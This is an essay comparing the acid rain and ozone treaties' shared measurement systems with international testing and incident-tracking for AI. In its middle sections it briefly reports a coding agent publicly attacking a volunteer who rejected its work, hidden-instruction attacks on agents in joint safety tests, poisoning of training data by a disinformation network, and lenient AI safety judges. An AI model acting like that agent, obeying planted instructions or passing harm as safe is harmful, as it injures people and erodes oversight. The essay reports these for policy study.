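# What the acid rain and ozone treaties teach about monitoring AI risks across borders

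## Acid rain, the ozone layer and AI risks that cross borders

European and North American governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, or Air Convention, in 1979 to deal with acid rain. The Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 protect the ozone layer, which sits in the upper atmosphere and shields the ground from the sun's ultraviolet light. When these agreements began, the governments involved distrusted one another and disagreed about how serious the problems were. They worked together to build ways of measuring the problems, and over the following decades they tightened the limits on pollution as the science improved.

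Artificial intelligence (AI) poses a similar problem. A company can train a system in one country, customers can run it in a second, and the damage can occur in a third. Governments that want to monitor these risks can do two main things. They can regularly measure what the most advanced systems can do, which is called capability monitoring, and they can track AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Members of the pollution treaties have done comparable work for decades, but some of their methods depend on how gases behave in the air, and software has no equivalent.

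### How the pollution travels

Acid rain starts with burning fuel. Coal and oil contain sulphur, which leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide. Nitrogen oxides form in any very hot flame, such as in a power station or car engine, because the heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Over hours or days, reactive molecules in the air and in cloud droplets turn these gases into sulphuric and nitric acid. Rain and snow wash the acids out, and some of the pollution settles on leaves and soil in dry weather. The pollution stays in the air for a few days at most, long enough for the wind to carry sulphur several hundred kilometres and sometimes more than a thousand.

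Where the acid lands matters as much as how much of it there is. Soil rich in limestone neutralises it, but the thin soils over granite in much of Norway, Sweden and eastern Canada cannot, so the acid washes aluminium out of the ground and into lakes, where it damages the gills of fish. Efforts to clean up city air made matters worse by sending the smoke elsewhere. In *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a collection of recollections by people who negotiated the Air Convention, the West German delegate Dieter Jost writes that governments often dealt with local smog by building high chimneys. The introduction concedes that the book may not be impartial.

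CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) behave very differently. Manufacturers put these gases into refrigerators, spray cans and foams because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, and rain does not wash them out. They last for decades, so they mix through the air of the whole planet, and a tonne released in Ohio does the same damage as a tonne released in Osaka. Eventually they drift up into the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten kilometres above the ground and holds about 90% of all ozone, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2010), one of a series of reports that two United Nations bodies co-sponsor. Up there, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and each one starts a cycle:

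Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Here O₃ is ozone and O₂ is ordinary oxygen. The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can then repeat the cycle, so a single atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica. A ring of winter winds, the polar vortex, traps air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from inactive compounds. The chlorine starts destroying ozone when the sun returns in spring. The size of the ozone hole therefore depends on the weather as well as on the chemicals. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and weather, reported in November that this year's hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average extent of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. The agency attributed its size to an unusually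 strong vortex. If chlorine and bromine had still been at their peak level of 2000, the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger. One bad year is therefore weak evidence about whether a treaty is working, and it takes a long record to separate the trend from the weather.

The chemistry also shaped the politics. Wind carries sulphur pollution from some countries to others, so the acid rain talks became a dispute between the countries that sent it and those that received it. CFCs harm every country, including the one that emits them, so countries argued mostly about who should bear the cost of ending emissions.

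### The rivals and the two treaty families

In 1976 the Soviet Union proposed a series of high-level European meetings, one of them on the environment. Several Western governments dismissed the idea as propaganda, pointing to Soviet human rights violations. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet official who later chaired the Air Convention's governing body, recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book that his colleagues then looked for a subject the West could not easily refuse. Acid rain suited them because the Scandinavian countries already cared about it and a Soviet study had found that several times more of it blew into the European part of the USSR than out. The study put the yearly damage to farming at more than $150 million.

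Norway's environment minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, visited Moscow in 1978, and the Norwegian and Soviet governments agreed to press for a convention together. Norway would bring in the Nordic countries, and the Soviet Union would bring in its allies. France, West Germany and the United Kingdom resisted, and the British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Norway and Sweden responded with data showing that several times more sulphur dioxide fell on their land than they emitted. Late in 1978, the first results from EMEP, a joint European programme of measuring stations and computer models, supported their claim.

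The dividing lines did not closely follow those of the Cold War. The Nordic countries sided with Moscow against much of Western Europe. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia doubted that they could cut their sulphur, and were about as wary of firm commitments as the British. Canada had a similar grievance against the United States, whose pollution fell on Canadian lakes. West Germany changed its mind only in 1982, when Germans came to believe that acid rain was killing their own forests.

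The negotiators settled on a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves binding limits to later agreements called protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty that adds specific duties for the states that choose to join it, so a government can belong to the convention and stay out of a protocol. The United Kingdom did this in 1985, when it declined to sign the first Sulphur Protocol, which required a flat percentage cut in emissions. The ozone treaties follow the same design. WMO (2025), the United Nations' weather agency, notes that states recognised the loss of stratospheric ozone as a global problem in the Vienna Convention. They set no limits on any chemical until the Montreal Protocol two years later.

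| Year | Acid rain | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Scandinavian delegates raise the problem at a UN conference in Stockholm | |
| 1974 | | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone |
| 1977 | EMEP begins | |
| 1979 | 34 governments and the European Economic Community sign the Air Convention | |
| 1983 | The Air Convention takes effect | |
| 1985 | First Sulphur Protocol | Vienna Convention; British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
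| 1987 | | Montreal Protocol |
| 1988 | Protocol on nitrogen oxides | |
| 1989 | | The Montreal Protocol takes effect |
| 1994 | Second Sulphur Protocol | |
| 1999 | Gothenburg Protocol, on several pollutants at once | |
| 2016 | | Kigali Amendment, on climate-warming substitutes for CFCs |

The sharpest division in the ozone talks was between rich and poor countries. Industrial countries had made and used most of the CFCs, and poorer ones did not see why they should give up cheap refrigeration to repair the damage. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries later deadlines, and funding followed. Every state has since joined, which WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* describes as rare for a treaty.

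Lawyers and researchers have already proposed the same two-step design for AI. Maas and Villalobos, cited in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), warn that a separate treaty for every AI issue could fragment international law, and recommend framework conventions instead. Cass-Beggs and colleagues have sketched a convention on global AI challenges with nine possible protocols. The first legally binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's 2024 agreement on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is also called a framework convention.

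### Steady pollution and sudden release

The Air Convention deals with continuous pollution. Its first article defines long-range pollution as pollution that travels so far that nobody can generally tell one source's contribution from another's. Norwegian lakes, for example, died from the combined emissions of many sources. Because the yearly total is what matters, measurements that arrive some months late are still useful.

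Accidents call for faster reporting than steady pollution does. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, the radioactive cloud had one source and one starting time, and people under its path needed to know within hours, so yearly averages would not have helped them. The instruments may overlap, since a station that samples air for sulphur can also sample it for caesium. But governments owe one another a warning when an accident happens, in addition to the regular data they owe on steady pollution.

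AI incidents correspond fairly well to accidents, and capability monitoring corresponds, less neatly, to the steady measurement of pollution. AI systems improve more or less continuously, many developers contribute, and governments care about the level and the trend. But EMEP's stations collect the acid itself as it comes down, whereas a test showing that a model can find security flaws in software measures something that may or may not lead to damage later. The tonnage of CFCs a country produces is probably a closer match. Production comes before the damage, and the tonnage means little without a sound theory connecting the two. Chemists had such a theory for CFCs by 1974. For most AI capabilities, the link to eventual harm is much looser.

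Some AI harm is continuous. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident warrants an international response and applies them to ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause. They worked badly for what the paper calls standing conditions, which are mild harms spread over a large population with no clear beginning or end. Its main example is OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A system that raised an alert whenever such harm existed would be on alert constantly.

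Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring AI harms the way banks monitor fraud. Banks always expect some fraud and react when losses rise past a set tolerance. Doing the same for AI would require agreed categories of harm and a continuous flow of data, but companies now publish only one-off research snapshots. The proposal asks AI firms for something like the routine emission reports that states submit under the Air Convention. Some cases fall in between, such as the sexualised fake images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak, which look minor individually but serious in total.

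Tran argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) that sudden crises push governments to act together because the consequences of doing nothing are obvious, while slow and diffuse harms tempt each government to wait for the others. The history of acid rain partly supports this. States did eventually cut emissions, but six years passed between the Air Convention and its first binding cut, and West Germany changed its position when the damage seemed to reach its own trees.

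### How an AI risk crosses a border

Like air pollution, AI agents can cause harm across borders. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, and it can work on a computer in another country as easily as on one next door. In one case that Gomez and colleagues include, a group with links to the Chinese state used Claude Code, a programming agent from the US company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries. The attackers, the developer and the victims were all in different places. Anthropic noticed the campaign and broke it up, so a private firm in a country that was not necessarily a target held the first evidence. Sometimes nobody has come forward with such evidence. In another of their ten cases, a coding agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its work, and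 neither its operator nor the model behind it is publicly known.

AI models also carry risk across borders. Many firms use a foreign model over the internet, and others download its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the working system. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on Llama, a model from the US firm Meta. If the chatbot gives wrong advice, local courts can deal with the company, but the foreign supplier's responsibility is unsettled. A fault in the underlying model can spread to every product built on it, in every country at once. Openly released weights are a little like CFCs, because it makes no difference where they were released and nobody can recall them. Theft has a similar effect, so Gomez and colleagues would issue an immediate international alert when weights are stolen, before anyone is harmed.

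Foreign sources can also contaminate a model. Gomez and colleagues describe the Pravda network, more than 280 websites with ties to Russian military intelligence, which fed pro-Kremlin disinformation into the text that AI developers collect for training. In an audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the network's stories 33% of the time.

Competition carries risk across borders even when nothing physical or digital crosses them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how a government or company may want stricter safeguards but hold back for fear that rivals will get ahead. Firms can also move to wherever the rules are loosest, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the problems that are harder to solve without international coordination. The report also notes drawbacks to coordination, since negotiations are slow and common rules leave countries less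 room to experiment. Of all the routes, competition is the hardest to monitor. If a company shortens its safety tests because a foreign competitor is about to release a model, outsiders can detect little, and the resulting harm may look like an ordinary accident.

### Nuclear weapons, and why pollution is a useful second comparison

People who write about international control of AI usually compare it to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Many of them discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The comparison is attractive because both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do enormous harm, and because the contest between the United States and China reminds people of the Cold War.

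The same literature raises many objections to the comparison. Software is much harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead AI development whereas governments built the bomb, and no event has yet produced the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where it breaks down, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, and it applies equally to comparisons with pollution.

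Pollution, unlike a bomb, causes harm that nobody intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that CFCs, which were used in refrigerators, often harmed people who had no part in making or using them. The paper compares this with the energy consumption of data centres, but the comparison fits a chatbot that worsens a user's delusions at least as well. Acid rain and ozone depletion both came from ordinary industry, much of it in private hands. Governments also had to start work while some of them still denied that there was a problem, which is closer to the present state of AI than the aftermath of Hiroshima is.

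Pollution is a poor analogy for deliberate attacks and an imperfect one for unintended harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits the success of the Montreal Protocol to scientific consensus, available substitutes and financial arrangements that addressed who pays. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate consequences for competition. Of the conditions behind the protocol's success, available substitutes may be the hardest to meet for AI. A power company has no use for sulphur dioxide and can strip it from the smoke while selling the same electricity. An AI developer often has no such option, because customers pay for the same skill at finding software flaws that alarms governments.

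## The shared measurement network of the acid rain treaty

The delegates who pressed for an acid rain treaty in 1978 had data to support their case because scientists had started measuring several years earlier. The OECD, an organisation of mostly Western industrial countries, ran a study of long-range air pollution in the 1970s. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, dates the study to 1972–75, while Sliggers and Kakebeeke's edited book has it running until 1977. The scientists found that emissions in one European country measurably changed the air and rain in others, and concluded that Western Europe could not deal with the problem alone. Eastern Europe, which the study had left out, shared the same winds.

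The Helsinki Final Act opened the way for cooperation with the Eastern bloc in the summer of 1975. In this agreement, which concluded the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Cold War blocs promised to work together on arms control, human rights and economic affairs. Norway made sure the environment chapter mentioned long-range air pollution. Lars Björkbom, who later chaired the Air Convention's working group on strategies, recalls that most of the agreement soon stalled. In his view, governments needed some way to keep talking and turned to the environment because cooperation there posed little danger to the balance between the blocs.

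A task force under Leslie Reed, a British official, drew up a measuring programme in 1976, and EMEP's steering body first met on 31 August 1977. Governments signed the Air Convention two years later, so the negotiators could write a working programme into the treaty. According to its own short history (EMEP, 2012), EMEP took over the stations from the OECD study.

### Stations and laboratories

Each country runs and pays for its own stations. Staff collect samples of air and rain, often in remote places where no nearby chimney can mask pollution from far away. A laboratory measures the sulphur in the samples, and the country sends the results to the Chemical Coordinating Centre at the Norwegian Institute for Air Research.

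The centre's job is to ensure that measurements from Hungary can be compared with measurements from Finland. Its staff write instructions for sampling and analysis and check the data that countries send in. They also organise comparisons in which many laboratories analyse the same material, so that any difference between the results comes from the laboratories and not from the rain. Sometimes they have institutes bring their equipment to one place and measure the same air over the same period, which catches mistakes in sampling as well as in analysis.

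In their chapter on the programme in Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book, Toni Schneider, EMEP's first chairman, and Jürgen Schneider recall that the first reports were poor, mainly because national laboratories delivered their data late or incomplete. Results became much more comparable after a series of rigorous laboratory comparisons. Visits from the Norwegian centre's experts also helped, although some Eastern bloc governments were slow to let them see the stations.

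The scientists also had to keep diplomats from slowing the work down. United Nations practice required reports in English, French and Russian before anyone could approve them. The steering body persuaded higher officials to accept technical reports in English only and, after several confrontations with the countries' permanent representatives, won the same concession for the reports of its own meetings. Its leading members also met unofficially, usually in the hotel where the Soviet modellers stayed, and found solutions over vodka to problems raised in the official meetings.

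### Two modelling centres and one border

Staff at a station can measure the pollution that lands there but cannot tell where it came from. To work that out, modellers calculate where pollution travels and lands, using a map of emissions, records of wind and rain, and the chemistry of sulphur. They then compare the result with the stations' measurements. EMEP had two centres for this work, one at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo and one at the Soviet weather service in Moscow.

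EMEP's modellers divided Europe into grid squares and needed to know how much sulphur each one emitted, but this information was hard to get. The Soviet official Valentin Sokolovsky writes that his government had no objection to reporting its total national emissions. It would not report them square by square, because a map of sulphur emissions would have shown where Soviet industry was. The United States was similarly reluctant, and after joining the treaty it made no commitment to submit the distribution of its emissions.

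In November 1978 Brundtland, the Norwegian minister, invited the experts to an informal meeting in Oslo, where the Soviet delegate described a way round the problem. The Moscow centre would calculate for itself how pollution spread inside the Soviet Union. It would give Oslo only the flux, meaning the amount of sulphur that crossed the western border. The terms were precise:

- Moscow would divide the border into segments of 150 kilometres.
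- For each segment it would report the sulphur passing overhead, added up through the whole height of the air, at intervals of six hours or less.
- It would give separate figures for sulphur dioxide gas and for sulphate particles.
- It would separate pollution of Soviet origin from pollution that had blown in from other countries.

Oslo would supply the same figures for pollution moving east, and the delegates suggested sending the data over the telecommunications network that weather services already shared.

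The modellers in Oslo could then treat the border itself as the source of the sulphur. They needed to know how much came over each stretch and when, but not which smelter had released it. The bargain was easier because, by the Soviet Union's own scientists' estimate, far more acid rain blew into the country than out of it, so the secret data concerned the smaller flow. Moscow's modellers also had some credibility, because they had tested their model on radioactive fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts met in Oslo and concluded that they could compare the two centres' results.

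Negotiators wrote the exchange of flux data into the Air Convention and then into the first three protocols on cutting emissions. Until 1991 the Moscow centre also made the calculations for the Soviet Union's allies. This was a weakness because other governments had to rely on Moscow's account of what happened behind the border. They could check it only by comparing the reported flows with measurements from stations farther west.

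The Moscow centre also lacked computing power. When EMEP's leaders tried to buy it a modern portable computer in the West, they ran into American export restrictions, and it took serious diplomatic negotiation to get one machine to Moscow.

### Who paid

In the early years the Nordic countries and the Soviet Union supported the coordinating centres, with help from the United Nations Environment Programme and voluntary contributions from other states. In September 1984 governments replaced this arrangement with the first protocol to the Air Convention, which dealt only with funding. It divided the cost of the centres among the members according to the United Nations' own budget scale, which depends mostly on the size of each country's economy.

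The budget for 2004 was small, at about $2.14 million, of which Germany owed $487,520, France $322,680, Russia $59,890 and Latvia $500. The United States and Canada chose how much to pay. Countries paid for their own stations separately, and probably spent far more on them. Even so, the introduction to Sliggers and Kakebeeke's book acknowledges that some countries carried a disproportionate share of the treaty's work as a whole.

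### The source-receptor matrix

EMEP's best-known product is the source-receptor matrix, a table showing how much of each country's pollution lands in every other country. Modellers build it by following one country's emissions at a time through the calculation. The formula behind it is short:

Dⱼ = Bⱼ + Σᵢ (sᵢⱼ × Eᵢ)

Here Dⱼ is the amount of sulphur that lands in country j in a year, Eᵢ is the amount that country i emits, and sᵢⱼ is the fraction of country i's emissions that lands in country j. Bⱼ is the background, the sulphur that modellers cannot assign to any country, for instance because it comes from natural sources or from outside the region. Σᵢ means adding up the results for all emitting countries, including country j itself.

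Three invented countries show how it works. Country A is large and upwind, country B lies in the middle, and country C is small and downwind. Amounts are in thousands of tonnes a year. Pollution that does not land in the three countries falls into the sea or elsewhere.

| Emitting country | Emissions | Share landing in A | Share landing in B | Share landing in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 5% |
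| B | 400 | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| C | 50 | 0% | 2% | 30% |

If the background in C is 10, the sulphur landing there is

10 + (0.05 × 1,000) + (0.10 × 400) + (0.30 × 50) = 10 + 50 + 40 + 15 = 115.

C's own chimneys account for 15 of the 115, so C could close all of them and still receive 100. If A and B each cut their emissions by 30%, C's total falls by 27, to 88. The table also shows that A would be the main beneficiary of its own cut, even if its government thinks of the cut as a favour to C. A 30% cut in A removes 300 from the air, of which 90 would have come down in A and 15 in C.

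The real matrix has several dozen rows and columns. Sliggers and Kakebeeke reproduce the one that EMEP calculated for 2000, and a small corner of it looks like this, again in thousands of tonnes of sulphur:

| Landing in | From the UK | From Germany | From Poland | From Norway | From all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 131.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 191.7 |
| Germany | 24.9 | 162.0 | 17.4 | 0.1 | 346.2 |
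| Poland | 8.3 | 28.3 | 226.9 | 0.2 | 389.8 |
| Norway | 13.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 74.3 |

Norway produced 5% of the sulphur that fell on it, and the United Kingdom produced 18%. Only about 2% of British emissions landed in Norway, and the flow from Norway to Britain rounds to zero. Norway was therefore very keen on a treaty, while the British saw less reason for one. Many governments had reservations when EMEP first produced its matrix of these flows, and the scientists needed many meetings to win them over.

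The published matrix gives no margin of error for its entries, although they had several sources of error. Governments supplied their own emission figures. The shares depend on the weather, so they change in a year with unusual winds. The formula also treats the amount of pollution that lands as strictly proportional to emissions, which is only roughly true because the chemicals that turn sulphur dioxide into acid can run short in very polluted air.

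The matrix itself gives some idea of the gaps, because it has a column for "other" sources that the modellers did not assign to any country or sea. That column accounts for 6% of the sulphur that landed in Sweden, 13% of Norway's and about half of Iceland's. The smallest entries mean little, because EMEP rounded them to the nearest hundred tonnes. The large entries would support the main political conclusion even if they contained sizeable errors. If the true British contribution to Norway were half the modellers' estimate, it would still be almost double Norway's own.

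So the matrix was accurate enough to settle who was polluting whom, but much less useful for deciding exactly how much each country should cut. Harald Dovland and his co-authors write in the book's introduction that the early results gave the direction of the reductions but not their size. When negotiators later combined the matrix with critical loads (estimates of how much pollution an ecosystem can bear) and cost models, they needed it to be more accurate. EMEP improved the modelling in the meantime. Its first model followed parcels of air along their paths, and the Oslo centre later replaced it with one that calculates what passes through fixed squares 50 kilometres wide. A 2003 review concluded that no better regional model existed in Europe.

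### Joint testing by AI institutes

Several governments now have public institutes that test advanced AI models, and ten members have formed a network to compare their methods. The British institute, UK AISI, lists them in its post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

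The network's first exercise was the closest thing yet to one of EMEP's laboratory comparisons. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its weights are public, so each institute could run its own copy. They used public tests that the strongest models had already more or less mastered, because they wanted to find out whether their methods agreed and cared little about the scores. One was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another was SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so that a model prone to making things up will lose marks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results:

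| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after correction | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The three institutes' results on the mathematics test differed by more than six points, even though the Americans and the Singaporeans had given the model the same worked examples. The institutes shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they resolved these differences, the gap shrank to 1.6 points.

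The 9.4-point gap on the reading test had a different cause. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans told it to reason step by step and spent time tuning the instructions to the test. Nobody had made an error, so the institutes decided it was more informative to report how the scores spread across different approaches.

Each margin of error in the table is about half a point, while the highest and lowest reading scores differ by nearly twenty times that. The margins presumably reflect chance variation within one institute's method and leave out the effect of choosing a different method. Anyone who read only the American result, 82.7 ± 0.3, would think the model's ability was known far more precisely than it was.

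A bottle of rainwater contains a definite amount of sulphate, so a laboratory that reports a different amount is wrong. AI testing lacks such a fixed reference, because a model's score depends on how hard the tester works to draw out its abilities, and no natural standard sets how hard that should be. When testing for dangerous abilities, it makes sense to use the highest score anyone has achieved, since a determined attacker will also work to draw them out. Even that score is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because the next tester may do better.

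*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes the network's second exercise, which tested whether models that behave safely in English also do so in other languages. The institutes used another AI model to mark the answers, and its marks looked fairly consistent across languages. But human experts who checked the marks found errors in several languages, especially those with little training text, such as Telugu, according to a summary by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The full report is *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025).

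In July 2025 the network published its largest exercise yet, on AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one half dealt with fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. Singapore ran most of the tests, and native speakers in the other countries marked the results alongside two AI judges. Depending on the language, the better AI judge disagreed with the humans about whether the agent had behaved safely in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges usually erred by being too lenient. In one task, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

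In some of the Canadian team's tests, the agents were less likely in Farsi than in English to carry out malicious instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file. This was because they were worse at using their tools in Farsi and broke down halfway through. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Measured harm can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to safety, and a monitoring network that tracked only that measurement would not show why it fell.

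The other half of the exercise tested hacking skills. The British, European and Australian institutes ran two openly available models on 119 practice challenges, normally ten times each, and then each institute varied one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference. Faults in the test environment mattered more. In one challenge the agents failed all twenty attempts, and the testers traced this to a virtual machine that could not reach a file on the internet. In another, the instructions named the wrong file. Signs of such faults appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, so the scores probably understate what the models could do. On about half of the 79 easier challenges, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so the repeated runs mattered too.

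In July 2026 the network (NAAIMES) issued its first common guidance, which is the counterpart of EMEP's sampling instructions. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) covers the steps of an evaluation in order, starting with the purpose of the test and how to choose it. Later parts cover keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and recording and debugging the runs. Smaller groups of members have also started to work together. For example, Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during routine office tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

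This work is useful groundwork, but it is not yet monitoring. EMEP publishes figures for each country every year. Seah and colleagues call the models in the agent exercise A to F and say that the models' capabilities were not the main concern. Governments cannot follow a trend from three exercises that used different models and different tests. The United States is also not listed as a participant in the language and agent exercises, though the hacking tests used software from its institute. That institute, CAISI (2026), says it will keep advocating in the network for US interests and for rigorous measurement. This resembles Washington's partial involvement in EMEP, except that this time many of the leading developers are American.

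### Could rival states run paired AI centres?

Washington and Beijing could use a version of the Oslo and Moscow arrangement. First, both governments would test the same open model, as the three institutes did in 2024, and work through the differences in their results until they understood them. Each would then test its own companies' models, with its own staff and on its own premises, and they would exchange agreed scores at regular intervals. Neither side would have to hand over a model.

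In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes as their first AI dialogue. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that they agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sharing such warnings requires much less of a rival than sharing test results. Mistrust is still an obstacle, and each side sees the other as the problem, according to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). But one could have said much the same about acid rain in 1978, and the centres still began work.

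A harder problem is finding an equivalent of the border for AI. Under the Soviet scheme, everything inside the country could stay hidden because any sulphur that concerned the neighbours had to cross the border through the air. Some AI models cross borders just as visibly. Without a treaty, foreign institutes can already test a Chinese model whose weights are public or an American one sold over the internet. They cannot see a model that a company keeps for its own use. That model might be the most capable of all, and someone with access could use it to attack a foreign target without the model leaving the building. An exchange of scores for exported models would therefore cover models that governments can already check and omit the ones they most want to know about.

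Companies guard their unreleased models closely, even from domestic rivals. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, came close to an agreement this year to stress-test each other's models. They did not conclude it, even though it would have covered only public models.

EMEP could publish its sampling manual because knowing how a station collects rain does not make the rain cleaner. AI test questions are harder to publish, because a developer that has seen them can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the score much less meaningful. Some are also dangerous, since a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains a fair amount of information about such weapons. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute says evaluators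 should report enough for others to understand and trust the results. According to UK AISI's summary, the paper also says they should withhold test sets on weapons and hacking, and methods for getting round a model's safeguards.

Paired centres could cope with this if each side kept its own secret questions and both also used a public set on shared models. Results on the shared models would give a rough conversion between the two secret tests, much as laboratories calibrate different instruments on the same sample. I expect the conversion to be unreliable, because two tests that agree on an older open model may not agree on a much stronger one. If one side reported a suspiciously low score for a secret model, the other would have no equivalent of a downwind monitoring station to check it against.

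### Tracing AI harm to its source

The matrix gave governments an agreed account of where the acid came from. No equivalent exists for AI harm. The nearest official step is a reported US proposal to discuss cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026).

In one respect, AI harm should be easier to trace than acid rain. A sulphur molecule from a British power station is the same as one from a Polish power station, so EMEP could only calculate each country's share of the yearly totals. An AI incident usually has a particular user, model and victim. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it may have a record of every instruction. Investigators with access to those records could, in principle, name the source of a single attack, whereas EMEP could not name the source of the acid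 that killed a single lake.

The problem is that companies own the records and some sources leave none. Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code espionage campaign, but the coding agent that attacked a volunteer remains untraced. When someone downloads a model's weights and runs them privately, the developer has no logs. A tracing system would need rules requiring developers to keep records for a minimum period, a legal way for foreign governments to request them, and some way to recognise which model produced a given attack or text. Governments would also have to use a common format to report the harm that reached them, as the stations do with rain.

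Governments would then have to agree on what counts as the source. A sulphur molecule comes out of one chimney in one country, but an AI attack can involve a developer in one country and an attacker in another. In the Claude Code case, the attack would be attributed to the United States if the matrix assigned harm by the developer's nationality, and to China if it used the attacker's. Each government would have an obvious preference, and measurement cannot settle which rule to use.

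Even an agreed matrix of past AI harm would be a poor guide to future harm. EMEP's formula works as a forecast because the wind does not react to policy. If Britain cuts its sulphur by 30%, the British share of what lands in Norway falls by roughly 30%, and no other country's sulphur replaces it. But if one developer blocks people who use AI for fraud or hacking, they can switch to another developer's model or an open one, and the harm may move to a different column of the matrix without shrinking. The shares would show where attackers found it convenient to work that year. Investigators could still use them, as perhaps could a government deciding which developer to approach first, but a negotiator could not multiply them by a proposed cut to calculate the benefit.

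## Joint scientific assessment

EMEP's stations measured acid that had already landed, but in the ozone talks of the early 1980s, governments had to decide about damage that scientists had mostly predicted rather than observed. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone would eventually be lost if CFC emissions continued at about their current rate. Its estimate was about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. Chemists kept remeasuring the speeds of the reactions involved, and each correction changed the estimate.

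British and European bodies wrote their own assessments, and the manufacturers also paid for research. A government that wanted to wait could usually find a respectable document to support delay.

### One assessment in place of several

Robert Watson, a chemist who ran NASA's research programme on the upper atmosphere, organised a single international assessment to replace the competing national ones. NASA shared the sponsorship with WMO, the United Nations Environment Programme, two other US agencies, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part and published the result in three volumes in 1986. They reviewed the laboratory chemistry, the atmospheric measurements and the computer models, and set out where specialists agreed and how large the remaining uncertainties were.

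In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the environmental policy scholar Edward Parson attaches great importance to who took part in the assessment. So many of the field's leading scientists had worked on it that a government or company that disliked it could not easily assemble a rival group of the same standing. The negotiators could then work from an agreed account of the chemistry as they argued, at length, about what to do.

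The assessment came too early to explain the Antarctic ozone hole, which no model had predicted. The cause was still in dispute when negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, so they set the hole aside and based the treaty's first limits on the older prediction of a slow global loss of ozone.

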